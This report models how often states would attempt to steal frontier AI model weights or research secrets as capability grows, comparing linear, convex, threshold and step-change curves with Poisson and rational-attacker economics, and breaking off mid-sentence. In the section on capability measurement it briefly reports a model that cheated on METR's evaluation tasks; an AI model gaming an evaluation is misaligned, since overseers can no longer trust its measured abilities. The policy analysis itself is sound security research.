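# How state attack rates rise with AI model capability: linear, convex, threshold and step-change models

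## The quantity being estimated and the candidate curves

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and most of them keep their best models on their own servers and sell access rather than copies. A government that wants such a model, and can't build it or doesn't want to wait, may try to steal it. The probability of theft over the next year or the next five depends on how good the developer's defences are and how often states try to get past them. States should try more often as models become more useful to them, but the size of the increase and the shape of the curve are unsettled. No published study appears to have fitted a curve to state attacks on AI developers. Any estimate of the probability of theft still has to assume one, even if it is a flat curve where the rate of attempts stays the same from year to year.

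In this report, an attempt is one distinct, targeted operation by a state to enter a developer's systems. A scan, a phishing email or a query to a public interface doesn't count. The attack rate, λ, is the expected number of attempts a year against one developer. The success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt achieves its aim. The compromise probability is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds within a stated period.

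### What a state stands to gain

The most obvious target for theft is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the enormous computing power, data and expertise needed to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a stolen copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The only other thing the thief needs is the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a higher development cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

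The training bill is a poor guide to what a state would pay for the weights, though. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), rivals who obtained them could erase what may be years of technological lead and strip out the safeguards, many of which sit in the weights themselves. An opinion column in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, describes how China might use a stolen unreleased model. Its armed forces could use the model, its hackers could write malware that evades detection or look for zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about), and its developers could use a model built to automate AI research to make their own next generation of models.

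States can also target research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls these algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Stolen weights give a state one model it can use immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model it trains afterwards. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had stolen this technique before publication would have had nothing to run immediately, but each of its later models would have been better. Using a stolen method requires chips, data and engineers, so the same secret can be worth a great deal to one government and very little to another.

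Important secrets are also easier to exfiltrate than weights because they are much smaller. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) compares 1 kilobyte of secrets with 2 terabytes of weights. Dean describes this as a gap of about a million times, but the figures give a ratio of two billion. An estimate of the compromise probability p therefore has to specify the target, since p should be a good deal higher for the secrets.

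Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a third way to get at a model's abilities, and it requires no break-in. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with their government's awareness. The agencies say this significantly shortened development times and cut training costs. The queries don't count as attempts, but they affect the incentive to make one, because a state's spies don't need to steal what its companies can get by querying a model.

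A model's strategic value is what a state believes it would gain by obtaining the model or the secrets behind it. The index v measures this value relative to today's, so v is 1 now, and at v = 2 a state would expect to gain twice as much. Strategic value is a belief held by officials, so it may not rise and fall with benchmark scores.

### The attackers in question

Most of those who try to break into technology companies are not states. RAND sorts attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money that go into them. Each definition describes a team, and an operation belongs in the class if it is about as capable as that team or less capable.

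| Class | RAND's label | Team | Duration | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
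| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes apply to operations rather than to the people who run them. A skilled hacking group that sends out an untargeted, low-priority attack is running an OC2 operation, even if it is capable of more. RAND also describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so there is no sharp change at exactly $10 million.

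State attack rates here are the rates of OC4 and OC5 operations. OC4 includes many of the leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies. OC4 operations have advantages beyond their budgets, such as legal cover at home and the power to intercept communications. OC5 operations also have infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades.

RAND roughly estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Dean restates the OC4 figure as over 100 operations carried out a year globally, which changes it from an estimate of what states could do to a claim about what they do. Both versions include operations against every kind of target, not just AI developers. For scale, RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy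 agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

The budgets also bear on motive. Spending up to $10 million to obtain a model that cost $78 million or $200 million to train looks like a bargain, but spending $1 billion doesn't, unless the state values the model far above its training cost or can't train one at any price. However, these budgets are total costs. RAND points out that state agencies reuse their tools and infrastructure many times, so one more operation costs them much less than the full figure.

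### From attack rate to compromise probability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The lack of confirmed thefts could mean that states rarely try, that they try often and fail, or that they have succeeded without outsiders noticing. An estimate needs separate numbers for how often states try and how often they succeed.

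Risk analysts make the same split for ordinary cyberattacks. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*, a commentary on the 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the American standards agency, gives the example of attackers who flood a website with traffic. To estimate how often the site will go down, an analyst needs both the likelihood of attacks and the probability that an attack causes downtime.

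For AI developers, published work is more useful for estimating p than λ. RAND's experts scored 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with that method against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher if many attempts are likely, but it doesn't estimate the number of attempts. The scores also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to proceed given the cost and risk, so they partly measure motive as well as skill. An analyst who uses them for p and also includes motive in λ may count motive twice.

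Another way to estimate p is to break an attack into steps and multiply their probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives low, most likely and high estimates for each step of an extortion attack, such as 25, 60 and 90 per cent for gaining initial access. Multiplying the most likely values for the eight steps from initial access to carrying the data out gives about 8 per cent. The low values give 0.2 per cent and the high values 47 per cent. This range overstates the uncertainty because it assumes that every step is at its extreme at once. The figures don't transfer to weight theft by an intelligence agency, because they describe an extortion gang, but the method might.

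To combine the two numbers, suppose that attempts arrive as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that turn up at random times. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* defines it by the gaps between arrivals: they are independent of one another and follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. Such gaps have no memory. However long it has been since the last arrival, the expected wait for the next one is the same. The chance of exactly n attempts in T years is then

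P(n attempts) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer gets through the period unharmed if there are no attempts, or one that fails, or two that both fail, and so on. Adding up those cases:

P(no success) = Σ (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n! × (1 − p)ⁿ = e^(−λT) × e^(λT(1 − p)) = e^(−pλT)

The middle step uses the series Σ xⁿ/n! = eˣ with x = λT(1 − p). The compromise probability is whatever remains:

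**P(at least one success in T years) = 1 − exp(−pλT)**

The formula can be derived more directly by splitting a Poisson process. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture does the splitting by flipping a biased coin to send each arrival to one of two streams. If the arrivals are attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the successful attempts form their own Poisson process with rate pλ. The compromise probability is the chance of at least one success, which is 1 − e^(−pλ) over one year. With two attempts a year and p at 5 per cent, for example, pλ is 0.1 and the probability is 9.5 per cent.

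The attack rate λ and the success probability p affect the compromise probability only through their product, so a tenfold error in λ distorts the estimate exactly as much as the same error in p. While pλT is small, the compromise probability is close to pλT, so doubling the attack rate nearly doubles the risk. Once pλT is well above 1, compromise is already nearly certain and further attempts barely change the probability.

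The formula rests on several assumptions, which in plain words are these:

- Attempts come one at a time, and one attempt makes the next neither more nor less likely.
- The attack rate stays the same for the whole period.
- Every attempt has the same chance of success.
- Whether one attempt succeeds or fails has no effect on the others.

The assumption of a constant rate is the easiest to relax. If value changes over the period, the total expected number of attempts, ∫λ(v(t))dt, replaces λT, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. The formula can also allow for different chances of success. If OC4 and OC5 operations arrive separately, p₄λ₄ + p₅λ₅ replaces pλ, so twenty OC4 operations a year at 1 per cent each contribute as much as one OC5 operation a year at 20 per cent.

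The assumption that attempts arrive at random times is more doubtful. Intelligence agencies work in campaigns, and a newly found flaw in widely used software could prompt several campaigns in the same month. For the same average number of attempts per year, this bunching would usually make the chance of at least one success somewhat lower, because several successes in one month still count as only one compromise.

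Independence is the weakest of the four. Attackers learn. In the model of *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a defence that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker until the defender discovers the intrusion, after which the defender can repair everything. The likelihood of a breach is

L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−q)/q))^N

where n is the number of defences, q the chance of breaking one defence in one try (the paper writes p), u the chance that a try goes unnoticed, and N the number of attackers. The exponent is the average number of failed tries it takes to get past all n defences. With five defences, a 20 per cent chance per try and a 90 per cent chance of staying unnoticed each time, an attacker needs about twenty failures and gets through undiscovered roughly 12 per cent of the time. Three such attackers bring the likelihood of a breach to about 32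 per cent. (The inputs are invented.) What drives the risk here is the number of separate attackers and how patient they can afford to be. A count of attempts that treats one agency's tenth try like its first would miss that.

Shared weaknesses also make it misleading to put an average p into the formula. Suppose a developer's security is equally likely to be poor or excellent, so that p is either 10 per cent or zero, and twenty attempts are expected. Using the average p of 5 per cent gives a 63 per cent probability of compromise. Calculating the probability for each case and then averaging gives 43 per cent, because every attempt fails if p is zero.

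*MAGIC* (2022), a method for assessing how often an organisation will suffer cyber incidents, also treats attack attempts as independent trials with a fixed chance of success, and offers the Poisson distribution as an alternative way of counting them. It recommends a fresh assessment after any successful attack, because the organisation's defences should have changed. This hardly matters for the chance of a first success, because the calculation ends once an attack succeeds. Failed attempts that the developer detects do matter, because they also prompt repairs, which lower p.

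### Four candidate curves

The formula takes λ as an input. The four models below are the simplest ways λ could depend on v. Each gives the total rate across all states, and λ₀ is today's rate, at v = 1.

In the linear model, λ(v) = λ₀v, so each added unit of value adds the same number of attempts. Such states spread their effort across targets roughly in proportion to each target's value, and they don't treat any level of capability as a threshold.

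In the convex model, each unit of added value adds more attempts than the one before. The curve could be a power function, λ(v) = λ₀vᵏ with k above 1, or an exponential, λ(v) = λ₀e^(c(v−1)) with c above 0. States might produce such a curve if those already attacking increased their efforts while others started attacking.

In the threshold model the rate stays at λ₀ up to a critical value v* and climbs continuously from there: λ(v) = λ₀ + b(v − v*) for v above v*. States keep up a background level of spying on the developer, as they might on any large technology company, until the model is worth more than the other things their hackers could be doing. Then effort grows with value. (A mathematician would call this curve convex as well, though not strictly so. The name "convex model" is for curves that steepen all the way along.)

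In the step-change model, the rate is λ₀ below v* and jumps to a new level λ₁ at v*. This would happen if a state's leadership decided at that point that frontier AI was a national priority and directed its agencies accordingly. Extra capability does not affect the rate before the decision, nor does it afterwards, because the agencies are already working at the level they were told to.

The attack rate of a single state and the total across states can follow differently shaped curves. If ten governments each increase their attacks suddenly, but at ten different values of v, the total rises in steps that could roughly resemble a straight line or a convex curve. The step-change model fits the total only if one attacker dominates or several increase their attacks at about the same value of v.

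In a running example whose numbers are all invented, states make two attempts a year on one developer today, so λ = 2 at v = 1. The threshold is at v = 2, and the step is at v = 2.5.

| Model | Attack rate λ(v) | v = 1 (today) | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2v | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Convex (square) | 2v² | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Convex (exponential) | 2e^(v−1) | 2 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| Threshold | 2 up to v = 2, then 2 + 10(v − 2) | 2 | 2 | 12 |
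| Step change | 2 below v = 2.5, then 30 | 2 | 2 | 30 |

The example keeps p fixed so that only the attack rate changes, but real states would probably raise both. A government that came to want a model badly enough could replace an OC4 operation with an OC5 one. This would still count as one attempt in λ, but p, its chance of success, would be higher.

By v = 3 the highest rate in the table is five times the lowest. The order of the curves also changes as v rises. At v = 2 the threshold and step-change models give the fewest attempts, half as many as the linear model. The threshold curve overtakes the linear one at v = 2.25, and the step-change rate is the highest from v = 2.5 to v = 3. An analyst who chose the most cautious curve at v = 2 would choose the square, and at v = 3 would plan for 18 attempts a year, compared with 30 under the step-change model.

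At v = 1 all five models give 2 attempts a year, because each curve starts from today's rate. Measuring that rate more accurately would move all five curves up or down together, so it can't show which model is right. Measuring the rate again after a small rise in value would help only a little. At v = 1.1 the linear model gives 2.2 attempts a year, the exponential 2.21 and the square 2.42, while the threshold and step-change models still give 2.

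## Why the shape depends on how capability is measured

Because nobody publishes figures for models' strategic value, anyone fitting one of the four curves will end up plotting attempts against a published capability score. That plot combines how a model's value to a state grows with its capability and how the number of attempts grows with that value. If c is the capability score, the plotted curve is λ(v(c)), and either relationship can bend it.

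Calculus separates the two. A curve steepens where its second derivative is positive, and for the combined curve

d²λ/dc² = λ″(v) · (v′(c))² + λ′(v) · v″(c)

The term λ″(v) · (v′(c))² comes from the behaviour of states, and it is zero if they follow the linear model. The term λ′(v) · v″(c) is positive whenever each extra point of capability adds more value than the last. The plot can therefore be convex even if states respond linearly to value. The two terms can also cancel out. If attempts rise with the square of value, and value rises with the square root of the score, the plot is a straight line even though states' response to value is convex.

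### Two measures of the same models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates the difficulty of the tests along with the ability of the models. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The zero is arbitrary, though, so a score of 160 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

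METR, an American research nonprofit, measures capability differently. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The scale has a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice another.

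Many models have scores on both measures, and the table below shows three of them. The ECI values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The horizons for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
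| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 155.0 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

From o3 to Opus 4.6, the ECI rose by 8 points and the horizon grew almost sixfold, doubling roughly every 3 points. The horizon doubled about every 3.6 points between o3 and GPT-5 and every 2.8 points between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. If states' attempts rise in proportion to the horizon, the same behaviour forms a straight line when plotted against the horizon and an exponential curve, doubling roughly every 3 points, when plotted against the ECI.

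The figure of 3 points is uncertain. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and some fell by up to 20 per cent. The Opus 4.6 horizon includes the correction, but the other two predate it. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20 per cent, the horizon would have doubled every 2.4 points from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

The choice of models matters more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, lists GPT-5.4 at 5.7 hours and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6.4 hours. Both are about half the Opus 4.6 figure, although all three models are within 2 points of each other on the ECI. With GPT-5.4 as the end point instead of Opus 4.6, the horizon has doubled only every 6 points since o3. METR also found that leaving out tasks that anyone can look up online cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours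 11 minutes, which would bring the rate from GPT-5 onwards to about 5 points per doubling. Epoch AI's rule of thumb when it launched the index was also 5 points per doubling.

The long-run trends lead to similar estimates. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That is 5 points per doubling of the horizon using Metavert's doubling time of 129 days since 2023, or 3.4 points using the 89 days from METR's January data for the period since 2024. Anything from 3 to 6 points seems defensible. The relationship between the horizon and the ECI score looks roughly exponential at any of these rates, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the horizon to put progress on an approximately linear scale.

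Measurements of newer models are too unreliable to settle the question. The last model METR logged, in May 2026, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert lists its time horizon as 17.4 hours, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR declined to endorse any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

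A state might also care about reliability, since an agency that wants a model to run a break-in unattended may have little use for one that fails half the time. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, from 4.9 to 12 hours, while its 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4, from 49 to 70 minutes.

How capability is measured has a large effect on a forecast. Suppose that the linear model in the running example starts at two attempts a year, and that the ECI frontier rises by another 14 points over the next year from 162.5, the best score in Epoch AI's data. An analyst who treats value as proportional to the ECI score would expect value to rise by 9 per cent, giving 2.2 attempts a year. An analyst who treats value as proportional to the horizon, and assumes that the horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, would expect value to rise sevenfold, giving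 14 attempts. If the horizon doubles with every 3 points, the forecast is 51. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has shown that value is proportional to either measure. The highest forecast is more than twenty times the lowest, even though all three assume that states respond to value in the same way.

The assumption that attack attempts are proportional to the ECI score is the only one that can be ruled out. Epoch AI could add 1,000 to every score without changing anything about the models, and a forecast based on that assumption would then show almost no growth in attempts.

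### What survives a change of scale

As in the example above, any smooth, always-rising curve of attempts per year against a capability score becomes a straight line if each score is replaced with its corresponding attack rate. A model whose old score corresponded to 7 attempts a year gets a new score of 7, and a model whose old score corresponded to 12 gets 12. The new scale ranks the models in the same order as the old one, and models that were close together remain close together. In symbols, if λ = f(x), then setting y = f(x) gives λ = y.

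Changing the capability scale can turn any smooth rising curve into a straight line, or a straight line into any such curve. The claim that attempts grow convexly with capability is therefore meaningful only if the scale is specified. Otherwise, the convex model can't be distinguished from the linear one.

A jump, however, stays the same size under any continuous change of the capability scale. Changing the scale moves points left or right but never up or down, and a continuous change opens no gap between the two sides of the jump. In the running example's step-change model, the rate goes from 2 to 30 attempts with nothing in between, so the jump is 28 attempts on every such scale.

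A flat stretch of the curve also stays flat when the capability scale changes, because all its points are at the same height. The threshold model therefore keeps its flat part and the place where it ends, although a change of scale can round off the corner. This makes the threshold and step-change models easier to test in one respect, because any score that ranks AI models correctly by their value to a state will do, even if its spacing is wrong. The advantage is smaller in practice, because with a handful of attempts a year and a few major AI model releases, a steep climb and a jump would look much the same.

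The convex model is meaningful because its index v is defined on a scale. It measures the gain a state expects, which could in principle be expressed as the most the state would pay for it. It therefore makes sense to ask whether attempts more than double when v doubles. Answering that requires an estimate of v, and the ECI and the time horizon give very different estimates.

Plotting attempts against the calendar doesn't avoid the problem, because capability has jumped. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The release raised the best ECI score from 130.0 to 136.6. Epoch AI found that two separate lines fit the trend best, with a one-off jump between them and progress two to three times faster afterwards. If value follows the horizon, which doubles every 5 ECI points, the release multiplied value by 2.5. Under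 the linear model, states would have increased their attempts by the same factor, and a monthly chart of attempts could have shown a sudden rise even though there was no critical value.

### Value as a lead over the attacker

So far, the value of stealing a model has depended only on how good the model is. On a rival view, it depends on how much better the model is than what the state already has. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind the frontier, stolen frontier weights add little value. On this view, the attack rate could stay flat while capability rises sharply, as long as the attacker keeps pace, and it could fall if the attacker catches up.

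AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China steals one American model but not its successors. One of its writers called the choice not to have China try again a toss-up. The reasoning was that the American developer could quickly make another theft harder and slower, and that China was only two or three months behind while another operation would take months to prepare, so the gain wouldn't justify the extra effort. A researcher who commented on the scenario before publication thought China probably would have stolen again. The objection was mostly that smaller models and better compression would make it easier to get the weights out past upload limits, which doesn't show that closing a two-month gap is worth a major operation.

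Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the average Chinese lag behind the American frontier at 7 months from 2023 to the start of 2026. The September data suggest that the lag has since shrunk. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, scores 157.3, a level American models passed a little over four months earlier with GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Given the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score, the lag could be anywhere from just under three months to about seven. Moonshot also scheduled the weights for public release, so the gap between China and the United States is currently about the same as the gap between open and closed models. For a state with no frontier developer of its own, the obvious alternative to stealing a model is to use the best open-weight one, so a release like this narrows the gap for every such state.

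A general index may understate the closed models' lead in the skills that intelligence agencies want most. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports British and American government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability. In a benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities, the most capable closed models gained full control of the target on about 20 and Kimi K3 on none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates the gap for ordinary customers. It is still the right comparison for estimating the incentive to steal a model, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

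Developers' unreleased models are further ahead still. According to Metavert, METR judged in its report on February and March 2026 that the best internal models probably had horizons of at least 16 hours, when the best public model had a horizon of about 12. Banerjee considers unreleased models the more attractive target if they speed up AI research. In Banerjee's example, a model makes its owner's research five times faster, so a three-month lead would equal fifteen months of progress at the old pace.

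How much the developer's lead grows depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does for absolute capability, so the lead can't be treated as a simple number of months. Suppose the developer's best model has a horizon of 12 hours and the attacker's has 6, and both grow sevenfold over a year. The attacker is no further behind in months, and the ratio between the horizons is still two to one, but the gap in hours has grown sevenfold, from 6 to 42.

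The two views are compatible, because the lead determines how long a stolen model would stay ahead of the state's own, and absolute capability determines how much each of those months is worth. A four-month lead in chatbots would hardly justify a $10 million operation, but the same lead in systems that can break into a rival's networks or design their own successors might justify a much bigger one. Attack rates should then rise with capability even at a constant lead, though more slowly if the lead is shrinking.

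RAND's definition of an OC4 operation has a team working for a year, which is longer than the current lag. A state that set out today to steal a particular model could find that its own companies had matched it before the operation ended. It would make more sense to gain lasting access to the developer and take the newest model when the chance came. The relevant value is then officials' guess at what it will be in a year.

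### Perceived value

Officials also have to guess the value of today's models, using company announcements and perhaps benchmarks. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that developers, who need to raise enormous sums, combine frequent releases with claims about how dangerous their models are, especially for cybersecurity. Such claims can prompt governments to act quickly. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. This kind of capability reportedly led the American government, in June 2026, to require licences before foreigners could use the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it withdrew the models worldwide.

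That was the developer's own government, and it was regulating the models, not stealing them. But foreign intelligence agencies could read the same announcement, and the withdrawal gave them another reason to act. Governments that had been able to buy access to the models lost it without warning, as did anyone who hoped to distil them. Stealing the weights became more valuable to all of them, although the models hadn't changed.

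The perceived value of stealing a model can also fall without any change in the model. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 under the title "Open Frontier Intelligence" on 16 July 2026, and the government test results came out on 23 July. An official who believed the announcement would have thought China had little left to gain from stealing American weights. The test results would have given that official reason to reconsider, at least about hacking ability.

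Perceived value changes in steps even when capability improves smoothly, because announcements and releases come on particular days. States that respond in proportion to perceived value will increase their efforts at those times, and each increase could easily be mistaken for evidence of the step-change model. Also, if an operation takes months to plan, the attempts a developer sees in October may be a response to something announced in spring, and plotting them against October's capability scores would give the wrong curve.

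## What models of a rational attacker predict

Economists have modeled how an attacker behaves when it decides how often to attack by weighing what it would gain against what it would give up. For a single state, the resulting curve has a threshold and flattens out above it, unlike any of the four candidate curves. Convex curves and jumps can still arise, but a rise in the potential gain is not enough to produce them.

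### Paying for each attempt

In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) describe an attacker who gains G from a breach, pays c for each attempt and succeeds with probability s per attempt. (Here s is the earlier success probability p, and c is a cost instead of a capability score.) The model derives from one that RAND researchers posed around 1951, in which the attempts were weapons sent to get through a target's defences.

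Since y independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^y, the attacker's expected net gain is

G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

It helps to write a = −ln(1 − s), which is slightly more than s when s is small. Then (1 − s)^y = e^(−ay), and one more attempt adds about Ga·e^(−ay) to the expected gain. This amount shrinks as y grows, because an extra attempt only matters if all the others fail. The attacker should keep adding attempts until the gain from another one has fallen to c. The best number is therefore

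**y\* = ln[(G/c)a] / a if (G/c)a > 1, and zero otherwise**

and the probability of a breach at that level of effort is 1 − 1/[(G/c)a].

Ebel and Mitra want to know how much a defender should spend, so they vary s and hold G/c fixed. Varying G instead would show how the number of attempts changes with value.

With s at 5 per cent, the attacker makes no attempts until G/c reaches about 19.5. The optimal number of attempts is about 14 at G/c = 40, 27.5 at 80 and 41 at 160, so each doubling of G/c adds about 13.5 attempts. Just above the entry point, G must rise by the cost of one attempt for the attacker to add another. At G/c = 160, adding one requires a rise more than eight times as large.

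With s at 5 per cent and G proportional to v, a single attacker of this kind that made the running example's two attempts at v = 1 would make 15.5 at v = 2 and 23.4 at v = 3. The highest of the earlier curves reaches 8 at v = 2. The threshold model is the closest of the four, but its rise is linear, while this curve is steepest at the start.

If value doubles with every 5-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, this attacker makes 13.5 more attempts with each such rise, so the flattening curve becomes a straight line when plotted against the index.

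RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of the entry point in dollars. If an attempt costs $10 million, the top of RAND's budget range for an OC4 operation, and s is 5 per cent, the attacker enters at G = $195 million, about what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. If reused tools cut the cost of another operation to $1 million, the entry point falls to $19.5 million. A state that valued a model at $2 billion, far above either entry point, would make about 45 attempts even at $10 million each, and would have a 90 per cent chance of success.

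That is hard to reconcile with the absence of any confirmed theft, unless thefts have gone unnoticed. The chance of a successful theft from a frontier developer may be far below 5 per cent, or the risk of exposure may deter states much more than the expense of an attempt. States may also value the weights less than outsiders assume.

### A contest against a fixed defence

Contest theory relates each side's chance of winning to the efforts of both sides. Its standard formula goes back to Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (2008), an essay first published in 1980 about spending to obtain privileges such as monopolies. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* illustrates the formula with two political parties, each of which wins office with a probability equal to its share of their total advertising.

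In the version for theft, an attacker who makes y attempts against a defence of fixed strength d succeeds with probability y/(y + d). Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, arrive at the same form by modelling a race. Attacker and defender each take a random time to find the same flaw, and the attacker gets in only by finding it first. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, rather than theft by states, but the race applies equally well to a hunt for software flaws in a developer's network.

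The attacker's expected net gain is Gy/(y + d) − cy. One more attempt adds Gd/(y + d)², and setting that equal to c gives

**y\* = √(dG/c) − d if G/c > d, and zero otherwise**

Majumdar and Chavan derive the same square root and the same kind of entry point. The table below uses d = 20 so that the two models have nearly the same entry point. The first attempt's chance of success is also nearly the same in both, at about 5 per cent.

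| G/c | Attempts, Ebel and Mitra (s = 5%) | Breach probability | Attempts, contest (d = 20) | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 14.0 | 51% | 8.3 | 29% |
| 80 | 27.5 | 76% | 20.0 | 50% |
| 160 | 41.0 | 88% | 36.6 | 65% |
| 320 | 54.6 | 94% | 60.0 | 75% |

The contest curve starts more slowly and ends higher. Later attempts keep more of their value in the contest because the breach probability approaches 100 per cent more slowly. This literature does not show which curve better describes break-ins. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both the ratio formula and a rival based on differences in effort from general axioms about contests, not from counts of intrusions.

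In both models, attempts flatten out as value rises, and one reason for this applies more generally. A rational attacker who cares only about the prize won't spend more than it is worth, so y can't exceed G/c. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker's best effort has a tighter limit of 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of G/c, whatever the value of s. A convex curve would eventually cross the straight line G/c, so no single attacker of this kind can follow such a curve indefinitely while c stays the same.

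If better AI models lower the cost of an attack, c, as well as making theft more rewarding, G/c rises faster than G. In Ebel and Mitra's formula, this increases the number of attempts but doesn't remove the flattening unless costs fall extremely fast.

Competition between attackers can also push spending up. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes cases where rational contestants spend more to win a prize than it is worth. Only one contestant can win that prize, whereas two states can copy the same model weights, although the weights are then worth less to both if the aim was to get ahead of the other.

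### Several states with different entry points

States differ in how much they would gain from a frontier model and in what an attack would cost them, so they start attacking at different values of v, and some may never attack.

Suppose each state follows Ebel and Mitra's formula with the same s, and its gain is proportional to v. A state that entered at value vᵢ makes ln(v/vᵢ)/a attempts at value v. If n(v) states have entered by that point, total attempts rise with slope n(v)/(av). The total follows an S-shaped curve because it steepens while the number of attacking states grows proportionally faster than v, then flattens once no more states enter.

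Suppose eight states enter at v = 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6, with s again at 5 per cent. Together they make about 8 attempts at v = 3, 22 at v = 4, 46 at v = 5 and 70 at v = 6. Attempts rise by 8 from v = 2 to v = 3 and by 24 from v = 4 to v = 5. By v = 8 all eight states are attacking, and another unit of value adds fewer than 20 attempts. Someone with data only up to v = 5 would reasonably conclude that the curve was convex.

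This explanation for a convex curve requires many newcomers. RAND's top classes cover few governments, so n(v) may rise from one to two to three and then hardly change. The total would then have a few visible kinks.

### Choosing among targets

An intelligence agency may run a fixed number of operations each year, in which case it has to weigh an AI developer against its other targets, such as foreign ministries and arms manufacturers.

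Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, trace the contest formulas back to Luce's work on individual choice in 1959 and discuss the version that McFadden developed for econometrics in 1974. In McFadden's version, known as the logit, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its appeal. If a state runs N operations a year, and an AI developer's appeal is βv, then

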